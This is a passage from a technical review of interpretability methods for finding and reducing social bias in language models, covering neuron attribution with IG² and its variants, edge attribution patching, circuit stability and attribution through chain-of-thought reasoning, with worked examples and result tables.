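Here d₁ and d₂ are the two groups, and P(d₁ | αw̄) is the probability of the first group when the neuron's activation is αw̄. The baseline is an activation of 0. Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps, so a neuron with an activation of 2 takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.

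If only one neuron changes, then by completeness, the integral equals the gap at the neuron's real activation minus the gap at 0. For example, if setting the neuron to 0 shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.12, its score is 0.18, apart from approximation error. Running the model twice, once normally and once with the neuron at 0, gives the same number without gradients.

Gradients save time only if many neurons are scaled together, because one backward pass then computes the gradients for all of them. In BERT, scaling one neuron at a time takes 737,280 passes per prompt, whereas scaling each layer's neurons together takes 240. The published formula scales one neuron. If software scales a whole layer instead, the neurons' scores add up to the effect of zeroing that layer, and a neuron's score may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

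Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce a gap of 0.2. Zeroing one of them changes nothing, so each scores 0 when scaled alone. When both are scaled together, the gap is split between them and each scores 0.1. Scaling by layer can therefore find backup neurons that the one-at-a-time formula misses. Anyone who reuses IG² should check which version the software computes.

The absolute value in the formula can also hide an effect. If zeroing a neuron changes the probabilities from 0.4 for "female" and 0.3 for "male" to 0.3 and 0.4, the gap is 0.1 both times and the neuron scores 0, even though zeroing it reversed which group was more probable. With a signed gap, the neuron would score 0.2.

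Finally, Liu and colleagues label a neuron a "social bias neuron" if its score is at least 0.2 times the highest score in the network. If the highest score is 0.18, the threshold is 0.036. To reduce bias, they set the activations of the labelled neurons to 0, which is called neuron suppression. Because the threshold is relative, the method labels at least one neuron whenever any neuron has a positive score, even in a model with almost no bias. The number of labelled neurons therefore doesn't measure how biased a model is.

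### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues tested suppression on three masked models: BERT, RoBERTa and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text that goes against stereotypes. The table gives the StereoSet results. The ideal stereotype score is 50, and the ideal language modelling score (LMS) is 100.

| Model | Neurons set to 0 | Stereotype score | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.93 | 87.29 |
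| BERT | Found by IG² | 52.78 | 86.64 |
| BERT | Found by ordinary IG | 51.01 | 31.47 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| RoBERTa | Found by IG² | 57.43 | 91.39 |
| RoBERTa | Found by ordinary IG | 53.82 | 30.61 |
| FairBERTa | None | 58.62 | 91.90 |
| FairBERTa | Found by IG² | 53.44 | 91.05 |
| FairBERTa | Found by ordinary IG | 52.27 | 37.36 |

In RoBERTa, suppressing the IG² neurons moved the stereotype score about 40% closer to 50, with almost no loss of language ability. For the comparison with ordinary IG, Liu and colleagues explained the probability of each group separately and zeroed every neuron on either list. This also brought the stereotype scores closer to 50, but it severely damaged the models' language ability. An LMS of 30.61 is worse than the 50 that random choices would give. Ordinary IG picks out neurons that help to predict any gender word, for example, while IG² explains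 the gap between two gender words, where the effects of such neurons tend to cancel out.

In BERT, IG² labelled an average of only 1.09 neurons for gender, 14.57 for ethnicity and fewer than 4 for every other category. Which neurons it labelled depended more on the stereotype than on the template's wording. For ethnicity, about 11 of the 14.57 neurons stayed the same across templates, but two different combinations of group pair and adjective type shared only 0.34 on average. Suppressing the neurons for one stereotype may therefore have little effect on another.

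To check whether the choice of neurons mattered, Liu and colleagues suppressed the same number of random neurons in FairBERTa, and the gap hardly changed. For gender with unflattering adjectives, suppressing the IG² neurons shrank the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. This shows that the IG² neurons affect the gap, but random neurons are an easy comparison because most neurons have little effect on any single prediction. A harder test would compare the IG² neurons with others that influence the output just as strongly.

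The study also compared where bias neurons are located in RoBERTa and FairBERTa. The share in the last of the 12 layers fell from 36.4% to 26.4%, while the share in the first two rose from 2.9% to 26.0%. The average number of neurons barely changed, from 10.35 to 10.06, as one might expect with a relative threshold. Liu and colleagues speculate that FairBERTa is less biased because its bias neurons are further from the output. That may be true, but the study compared only one pair of models and did not test whether changing the neurons' location changes bias.

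### Forward-IG and Backward-IG

These results come from small models that fill in missing words. Lin and colleagues extended the approach to the decoder models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They wanted to compare more than two groups at a time and to find the words that trigger bias in each model instead of choosing them in advance.

First, GPT-4 suggests adjectives and nouns that might trigger stereotypes. The method keeps the words that make the model's predictions of a person's group most certain. For gender in Llama 3.1, the top five adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". Two attribution methods then use these words in opposite directions.

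Forward-IG gives the model a stereotyped word and asks for the group. It measures certainty with entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and low when they are concentrated on one group:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For two groups with probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy H is 0.69. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. Forward-IG replaces the probability gap with 1/H, which rises from 1.44 to 3.08 in this example, and integrates the gradient of 1/H as the neuron's activation goes from 0 to its actual value. A neuron gets a high score if it makes the model more certain of either group. One drawback is that 1/H grows without limit. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 17.9, so a few prompts with near-certain answers can dominate a neuron's average score.

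Backward-IG names the group and asks the model to choose among the stereotyped words. Suppose that, when the person is male, the model gives "cheerleader" a probability of 0.2 and "delegate" 0.8, and that it does the reverse when the person is female. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart such distributions are:

JSD = average over groups of Σ p(word) ln [p(word) / m(word)]

Here m is the average of the groups' distributions, which is 0.5 for both words. Each group's distribution diverges from m by 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19, so the average divergence is also 0.19. It would be 0 if the model gave the groups identical distributions. Backward-IG integrates the gradient of this average divergence, again in 20 steps.

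Both methods score the inputs to the model's final step, which computes the logits. Lin and colleagues call these inputs neurons, but they are entries of a token's representation, which every layer helps build, rather than feed-forward neurons. The intervention is also much broader than in BERT, fixing 10% to 40% of the entries at a constant between −2 and 2. Lin and colleagues chose both the percentage and the constant by search.

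The table gives results for Llama 3.1. In the WinoBias test, the model fills in a pronoun, for example in a sentence about a developer who argued with a designer. The WinoBias gap is how much more often the model picks the stereotypical pronoun than the other one.

| Measure | Unmodified | IG² | Forward-IG | Backward-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet gender, stereotype score | 77.34 | 77.34 | 68.75 | 69.84 |
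| StereoSet gender, LMS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.44 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 54.50 | 59.00 | 66.45 | 74.46 |
| BBQ accuracy, questions with evidence | 91.18 | 89.46 | 88.87 | 88.95 |
| WinoBias gap | 25.26 | 14.64 | 5.06 | 1.02 |

Both new methods reduced bias more than IG² did, with a small loss of accuracy. On Llama 3.2, IG² reduced the WinoBias gap from 91.42 to 0.25, but the model then gave an answer other than the two pronouns 13% of the time. Backward-IG reached a gap of 3.04 with no such answers. Mistral was an exception, as IG² cut the gap from 22.47 to 2.28 without this problem, while Backward-IG only reduced it to 12.38.

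The most practical result is on predicting people's occupations from their biographies, a task where De-Arteaga and colleagues had found gaps between men and women. Backward-IG reduced the typical gap across occupations in Llama 3.2 from 25.6 to 10.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0%. Because accuracy rose, the smaller gap probably reflects a real reduction in bias rather than damage to the model.

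### Less bias or a broken model?

A model that answers at random shows no preference for any group. Lin and colleagues prove a bound that makes the same point:

|change in bias| ≤ steepness of the bias measure × size of the change in the output

A large reduction in bias therefore needs either a large change to the output or a bias measure that is very sensitive to small changes. In their search over settings, the change often did harm, though the bound does not imply that it must. For gender in Llama 3.1, fixing the top 40% of Forward-IG's entries at 2, an unusual value, brought the stereotype score to 47.78, close to the ideal, but LMS fell from 100 to 70.31. Setting the same entries to 0, the usual form of suppression, had much less effect, leaving LMS at 98.44 and the stereotype score at 71.43.

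In the random control, fixing random entries left the WinoBias gap on Llama 3.1 at 25.65, about where it started, but cut the gap on Llama 3.2 from 91.42 to 53.59. This large reduction contradicts Lin and colleagues' statement that random choices did not reduce bias at all. Forward-IG cut the Llama 3.2 gap much further, to 18.68, so the choice of entries mattered, but more than half of that improvement could have come from disturbing the model almost anywhere.

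The choice of settings may also make the StereoSet results look better than they are. Lin and colleagues chose the settings on half of the data and tested on the other half, except for the religion questions, which were too few to divide. But in every category, the final scores for Llama 3.1 match those in the tables from the settings search, so it is unclear whether the test data influenced the choice.

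### Four languages and seven kinds of bias

The same problem is easier to see in the multilingual study by Gamboa and colleagues, which measured general ability separately. They ran IG² on three open models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino to study biases about gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. Their prompts were CrowS-Pairs sentences with the group word left blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", where the two answers are "Women" and "Men". They used a signed gap, the probability of the more stereotyped answer minus that of the other, and zeroed the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

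They compared IG² with activation probability entropy, a method that uses no gradients. It records how often each neuron is active on sentences with each kind of bias and on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. A neuron that is active mostly on one kind of biased sentence has low entropy and counts as a bias neuron. The method doesn't measure how a neuron affects the answer.

| Model | BBQ bias before | After IG² | After entropy method | Exam accuracy before | Exam accuracy after IG² |
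|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 (−85%) | 0.38 (−20%) | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 (−22%) | 0.59 (−1%) | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 (−26%) | 0.37 (−5%) | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The exam questions test general knowledge and have four options each. Guessing would give 25%, so Llama lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Part of its 85% fall in bias may be a side effect of that damage, because a model that picks BBQ answers at random has a bias score of 0. Olmo provides better evidence that suppression can reduce bias by itself, since its bias fell by 26% and its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

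The way the bias score is computed also makes it more likely to fall. Gamboa and colleagues based it on the 150 stereotypes on which each unmodified model was most biased, giving the strongest biases the most weight. Almost any disturbance would tend to pull such extreme scores towards zero, and new biases on other stereotypes would not count. The study has no random-neuron control. The entropy method partly serves as one, because zeroing the neurons it selected had much less effect, but the paper does not report how zeroing them affected exam accuracy.

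Results varied by language. In Llama, IG² cut the English score from 0.37 to 0.05 and the German score from 0.21 to −0.01, while the entropy method raised the German score to 0.30. The German questions cover only gender, and the Filipino questions cover only gender and sexual orientation, so the scores don't show how the languages compare on other biases.

When Gamboa and colleagues ran IG² for each language separately, any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their 500 neurons. Two random sets of 500 from Llama would share about 0.1%. English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs with Filipino generally shared the least. Different kinds of bias shared much more, from 11.4% to 80.8%. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent bias in general.

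A simpler explanation for the overlap may be that some of the shared neurons help the model follow the instruction in every prompt to fill the first blank with one word, or help it name a group of people. This explanation also fits the contrast with BERT, where different stereotypes shared almost no neurons, although the BERT study labelled far fewer neurons in each case.

The study must have used a version of IG² that scales many neurons together. The search on Llama took 8.78 hours on one graphics processor for about 4,300 prompts, or roughly seven seconds per prompt. Scaling each neuron separately would have taken over nine million passes per prompt, too many to run in that time. The scores therefore do not measure the effect of zeroing single neurons, and the evidence that the 500 neurons matter comes from zeroing them as a group.

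Most of the neurons were in the last two of Llama's 32 layers, similar to BERT and RoBERTa, where they were also near the output. Disability was an exception, with more neurons in early layers. Olmo's developers published eight snapshots from the later stages of training, and the distribution of neurons over layers hardly changed between them. The later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave safely apparently did not move these neurons, although the training that produced FairBERTa did.

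### Is a neuron the right unit?

Tracing bias to a single neuron assumes that the neuron does something people can describe. Many researchers doubted this for years because neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. If this is right, zeroing a "bias neuron" also disturbs concepts unrelated to bias.

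Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons this way in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Researchers who share that view often use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations down into a larger number of simpler features.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes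 that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this argument. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some had several. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions based on neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders.

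An explanation can still require many neurons even when each one has a clear role. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A list of 500 bias neurons could therefore leave out most of what contributes to an answer.

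A neuron's effect on the output may matter more for bias than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name.

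IG² may well pick out neurons of this kind, because a neuron near the output that raises the probability of "women" will affect the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men" in almost any prompt. Such a neuron would have a single clear function, but it would be to produce a word rather than to encode a stereotype. Zeroing it would make the model less likely to write "women" even where the word is correct.

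Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. If models store stereotypes the way they store facts, zeroing one or two neurons should rarely remove a stereotype. The gender neurons in BERT, 1.09 on average, would then more likely transmit the signal than store the association.

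The debate applies differently to Forward-IG and Backward-IG because they change entries of a token's representation. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in these representations but not in feed-forward neurons, because the representations have to carry more information in less space. If so, single entries are a poor unit of analysis even if neurons are a good one, which could explain why Lin and colleagues had to change hundreds of entries.

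Another option is to learn the unit instead of choosing it in advance. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold train a small extra network on a model's gradients until one of the network's neurons encodes a feature such as gender, race or religion. They then use this neuron to determine which of the model's weights to change, and report that the changes reduce bias and preserve other abilities. Because they train the neuron to encode the feature, the method does not show that the model itself uses a single unit for gender.

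### Does suppression prove that a neuron stores bias?

Suppressing a neuron can show that it contributes to a biased answer under the conditions of the test, but not that the bias is in the neuron. For example, a neuron might make "she" more likely whenever the text has suggested a woman. It would be active after "My mother said that" and also after "The nurse said that", because the model associates nurses with women. Zeroing it would make "she" less likely in both sentences. The bias score would fall, but the model would still associate nurses with women and would be worse at completing the sentence about the mother, where "she" is correct.

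Methods for making models forget dangerous information have a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the information rather than remove it. A lower bias score after suppression could likewise mean that the model no longer expresses a stereotype in one test format but can still be influenced by it in another.

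Zeroing can also miss a neuron that contributes to bias, because a backup neuron may compensate for it, as in the example of two neurons that can each produce the whole gap. And since 0 may be an unusual activation for a neuron, zeroing it can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to bias. Giving the neuron the activation it has on the other member of a counterfactual pair avoids this problem, because the model produces that value on a real text.

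Three further measurements would make a claim about bias neurons much stronger. Researchers could report the ratio of the two groups' probabilities as well as the gap, since the gap can shrink simply because both probabilities fall. They could compare the suppressed neurons with others that change the output equally, and they could test sentences in which the group word is correct. In the nurse example, the last test would show that the neuron handles gender in general. The stereotype lies in whatever makes "nurse" activate the neuron, and to find it, researchers would have to trace the signal back from the neuron to the word.

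## Tracing bias through the connections inside a model

Researchers trace how "nurse" leads a model to predict "she" by looking for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that can produce this behaviour without the rest of the model. Several studies have found connections that carry gender or nationality bias, but which ones they find depends heavily on the prompts and settings. The model also uses many of these connections for ordinary language.

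### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its components read from this list and add their results to it. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward part, which this research usually calls an MLP layer.

Every component adds its output to the same list, so each one's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) draw this as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the input and one for the logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output.

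GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. It has so many edges because each head has three separate inputs. Two determine which tokens the head attends to, and the third determines what it copies. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 1,058 nodes and about 1.6 million edges.

Since a node's input is a sum, an experimenter can change what a single edge carries. For an edge from one head to another, they subtract the first head's usual output from the second head's input and add a different output.

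### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts and a number to explain. In the gender bias task that Hanna and colleagues used, the clean prompt might be "The nurse said that" and the corrupted prompt "The man said that". The number is the model's preference for "she":

M = logit of "she" − logit of "he"

The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the value on every edge. They then rerun the clean prompt with one edge set to its value from the corrupted prompt. If M falls from 2.0 to 1.5, patching that edge has an effect of −0.5.

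To test a whole circuit, the experimenter leaves its edges alone and gives every other edge its corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

b is the full model's score on the clean prompt, b′ is its score on the corrupted prompt, and m is the score with only the circuit intact. If b is 2, b′ is −3 and m is 1, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. They aimed for circuits that reach a faithfulness of 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges.

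The corrupted prompt affects what the method finds. "Man" is male by definition, while "nurse" is female only by stereotype. Any edge that carries gender information will therefore count as important, whatever the source of that information, so the circuit will include edges that handle pronouns in general as well as any that carry the stereotype.

### From the profession to the pronoun

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, used patching to find where the stereotype enters. They gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B prompts such as "The doctor said that". They then replaced the output of early MLP layers at the profession's position with the output for a profession with the opposite stereotype, using "nanny" for male professions and "wrestler" for female ones.

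Patching layers 1 to 5 reversed the model's preference between "he" and "she" in 75% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B, but in fewer for Llama-2-7B. Most of the text the patched models then generated still mentioned the original profession, so the patch had changed the gender without simply changing the profession, for example from doctor to nanny. In these models, the association between profession and gender seems to arise soon after the model processes the profession.

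Attention heads then copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun. Prakash and Lee ranked the heads with a gradient approximation and patched the top 10 to 100, but this never reversed the preference. Most heads in the same layer had similar scores, suggesting that they share the copying. Patching every head in the layers that contained the top 90 (an average of 15 layers in Llama-3-8B) reversed the preference in 80% of cases.

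Prakash and Lee tried to remove the bias by retraining only the early MLP layers, where it enters, on text with the genders swapped. This worked fairly well on Mistral-7B but had little effect on the two Llama models.

### Estimating the effect of an edge from gradients

Patching every edge of GPT-2 Small on each of the 986 prompts in the gender task would take about 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects for a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

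EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. EAP computes the gradient only on the clean prompt, so it can miss an edge whose effect has levelled off there, just as a plain gradient can miss a word.

Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σ ∂M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

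Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is now the number of steps. The averaging is the same as in integrated gradients, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

Suppose an edge carries a single number z, which is 2 for the nurse and 0 for the man. The preference for "she" rises from 0 to 3 as z goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 3. Patching the edge lowers the preference from 3 to 0.

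| Method | Gradient used | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | None | −3 (exact) |
| EAP | 0, at z = 2 | (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | (3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.2 | (0 − 2) × 1.2 = −2.4 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 1.5 | (0 − 2) × 1.5 = −3 |

The calculation assumes that z moves in proportion to the blend, so the five steps are at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. EAP would leave this edge out of the circuit, although the preference for "she" depends entirely on it.

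The advantage of EAP-IG over plain EAP varied by task. For choosing between "is" and "are", plain EAP found completely unfaithful circuits until it could include 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG did much better. The two methods performed more similarly on the gender task. Both did worse than exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges, but eventually exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8.

### Nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2

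Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for bias circuits in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used plain EAP, so their scores may contain the error shown in the example above.

The two nationality prompts were "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", repeated for 224 nationalities. The two gender prompts were "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", repeated for 320 professions. To corrupt a prompt, the researchers replaced the nationality or profession with either a meaningless string such as "abc" or a word for which the models had shown little bias ("Emirati" or "broadcaster").

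They tried two measures of bias, both based on the ten likeliest next tokens:

L₁ = average of (probability of positive tokens − probability of negative tokens)

L₂ = average of (probability of positive tokens)

A separate classifier judged whether each token made the sentence positive. For gender, male and female words replaced positive and negative ones. If the positive tokens for a prompt add up to 0.4 and the negative ones to 0.2, L₁ is 0.2 and L₂ is 0.4.

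Chandna and colleagues chose L₂ and the neutral words for their main analysis because the edges EAP selected then came closer to reproducing the full model's score. But L₂ is a poor measure of bias. Like the probability gap in IG², it can shrink just because damage to the model lowers all the probabilities. Neither measure compares one nationality with another, so only the corrupted prompt provides that comparison.

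The paper concludes that bias is highly localized. Ablating the top 40% of edges removed more than 90% of L₂ in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, while GPT-2 Large needed 60%. But 40% is far above the 1% to 2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, and amounts to about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 637,000 in Llama-2. The result shows localization only in the weak sense that the less important half of the edges contributes little.

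The highest-scoring edges also look general-purpose. For nationality in GPT-2 Small and gender in the two larger models, the top edge ran from the last MLP layer to the logits. For gender in GPT-2 Small, it ran from the input to the first MLP layer, which Hanna and colleagues describe as an edge that is often crucial to a circuit, whatever the task.

### Different wording, different edges

Chandna and colleagues found very little overlap between the top edges for a nationality prompt with and without "As expected". This suggests that the model has no single circuit for nationality bias, since the added phrase should hardly change such a circuit. The two gender prompts shared many edges, even though one was about a mistake and the other about a miracle. The nationality and gender prompts had almost no edges in common.

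The edges also changed when the researchers trained the models further on Shakespeare's works, which are unrelated to the prompts, even though they report that the bias stayed the same. A developer who had mapped a bias circuit would therefore have to map it again after any further training.

However, low overlap doesn't prove that the model works differently. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks and found that moderate overlap was a poor guide to whether one circuit could do the other's job. In one pair that shared 58% of its combined nodes, the first circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the second's task, but the second had only 0.20 on the first's. Running each nationality circuit on the other prompt would be a better test than counting shared edges.

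### Corrupting the edges to reduce bias

Chandna and colleagues then tried to reduce bias by giving the top edges their corrupted values while the model ran. They changed 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2, which is between 0.1% and 1.2% of the edges in each model. The table shows the change in bias and in accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Prompt used to find the edges | GPT-2 Small: bias | Grammar | GPT-2 Large: bias | Grammar | Llama-2: bias | Grammar |
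|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | +8.9% | −3.1% | −9.2% | −2.1% |
| Nationality, "As expected" | −30.4% | −18.1% | −71.3% | −4.7% | −35.4% | 0.0% |
| Gender, mistake | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.9% | −6.4% | −28.8% | −5.7% |
| Gender, miracle | −19.9% | −2.6% | −1.2% | −10.0% | −25.0% | −7.1% |

Corrupting the edges usually reduced bias, but by an unpredictable amount. In GPT-2 Large, adding two words to the prompt changed the result from a 9% rise in bias to a 71% fall. For gender in the same model, corrupting the edges damaged grammar more than it reduced bias. The best result was for the longer nationality prompt in Llama-2, where bias fell by 35% with almost no side effects.

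Performance at finding names in text also fell in nearly every case, by as much as 20% in GPT-2 Small. Some of the losses may come from how the researchers corrupted the inputs. For the grammar test, they replaced every noun with "XYZ", so the corrupted edges carried information about a meaningless string instead of a noun. The losses show that these edges also carry information unrelated to bias, but a less destructive replacement might have reduced performance less.

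### Would the same circuit turn up again?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like the result of an opinion poll. Their tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs, completing a span of years with a later year, and working out which of two people receives an object. They did not study bias.

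In GPT-2 Small, an edge's exact patching effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So an edge that matters for one prompt may matter much less for another, and EAP's gradient approximation adds further noise.

To see how this affects circuits, the researchers drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the circuit search on each. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 across models and tasks, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones, with averages of about 0.8.

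The search settings could matter even more. In a small Llama 3.2 model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task. The circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing between them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index in such resampling is above 0.8. The bias circuits may well fall below this threshold, because some rest on very few prompts. Llama-2 gave mostly negative completions for only 8 of the 224 nationalities, so its circuit for negative bias comes from 8 prompts per wording. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models, which have about a billion parameters, than in the much smaller GPT-2 Small, which is discouraging for efforts to map bias in today's far larger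 models.

### Correcting the gradient estimate

Some of the noise comes from the approximation, which researchers can improve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patched component, whereas earlier fixes had addressed error in the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response (how quickly its gradient changes) was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

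Their correction adds a second term to the gradient estimate:

estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Suppose M = a² and patching changes a from 1 to 3, so the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, which gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and brings the estimate to the true value of 8.

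Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. The score is 1 in this example, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can compute the score for every component and correct only the unreliable estimates.

A single correction would not help with the levelled-off edge in the nurse example, because the curvature there is also 0. A single correction can also overshoot when the change is large. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a version that divides the change into steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

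| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, who receives the object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives the object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Zhang and Wang did not test gender bias either. Their closest task is probably fact completion, since the link between nurses and women may resemble a stored fact more than a rule of grammar. The correction helped least on that task, where the error was still nearly 49% after five steps.

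They also compared their method with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which was about as accurate but would take roughly 25 days of GPU time per task on an 8-billion-parameter model. EAP-IG needs much less computation because it changes everything at once, but this means its scores can differ from the effect of changing one edge alone, however many steps it uses. Scaling a whole layer of neurons in IG² has the same limitation.

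### Gender bias without a circuit of its own

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested gender bias in GPT-2 Small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, finds components without corrupted prompts, which removes one of the choices that make circuits unstable. It uses 100 prompts with five paraphrases each to compute gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to improve its answers. It then averages the gradients over the paraphrases and looks for directions that many prompts share. An attention head scores highly if it contributes a lot to these shared directions and the gradients in its layer agree with one another.

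On prompts such as "The photographer wished that", the method's top ten heads in GPT-2 Small accounted for more of the model's pronoun preference than the top ten from EAP or EAP-IG. When a name signalled the gender, as in "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", the method needed 20 to 40 heads to reach a level that EAP-IG reached with 5 to 15. It also trailed EAP-IG on both kinds of prompt in Pythia-160M.

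Zhang and colleagues then compared the heads behind twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small. They found no heads dedicated to pronouns. The model seemed to choose pronouns using heads that mainly serve other tasks, especially matching verbs to their subjects. When they kept only the information that a small set of these agreement heads uses, the model's preference for the expected word rose by 2.20 logits on the gender bias prompts and by 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks. Other general-purpose heads also had strong effects on the gender prompts, so the larger number doesn't mean that the agreement heads matter more for gender than for grammar.

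If gender bias and grammar share heads, removing a "gender bias circuit" should make the model worse at grammar. Chandna and colleagues found that corrupting the gender edges in GPT-2 Small lowered performance by only 0.7% to 2.6%. But they changed about 1% of the edges, which reduced bias by only about a fifth.

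## Following influence through text the model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. A hiring model might read an application from a woman, write "She may struggle to lead a large team", and then answer No. Her name may have shaped that sentence, which can then influence the answer more than the name does. If an auditor computes attributions only from "No" back to the prompt, the name may get a low score even if it caused the rejection.

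Many studies avoid the problem by having the model answer immediately, and Wang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study of toxic comments. A method that explains an answer given after written reasoning also has to attribute the intermediate sentences.

### What a direct attribution misses

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls tracing an answer to the model's reasoning "thought attribution". It notes that the final response often highly condenses that reasoning, so much of what shaped the answer may appear only in the intermediate text.

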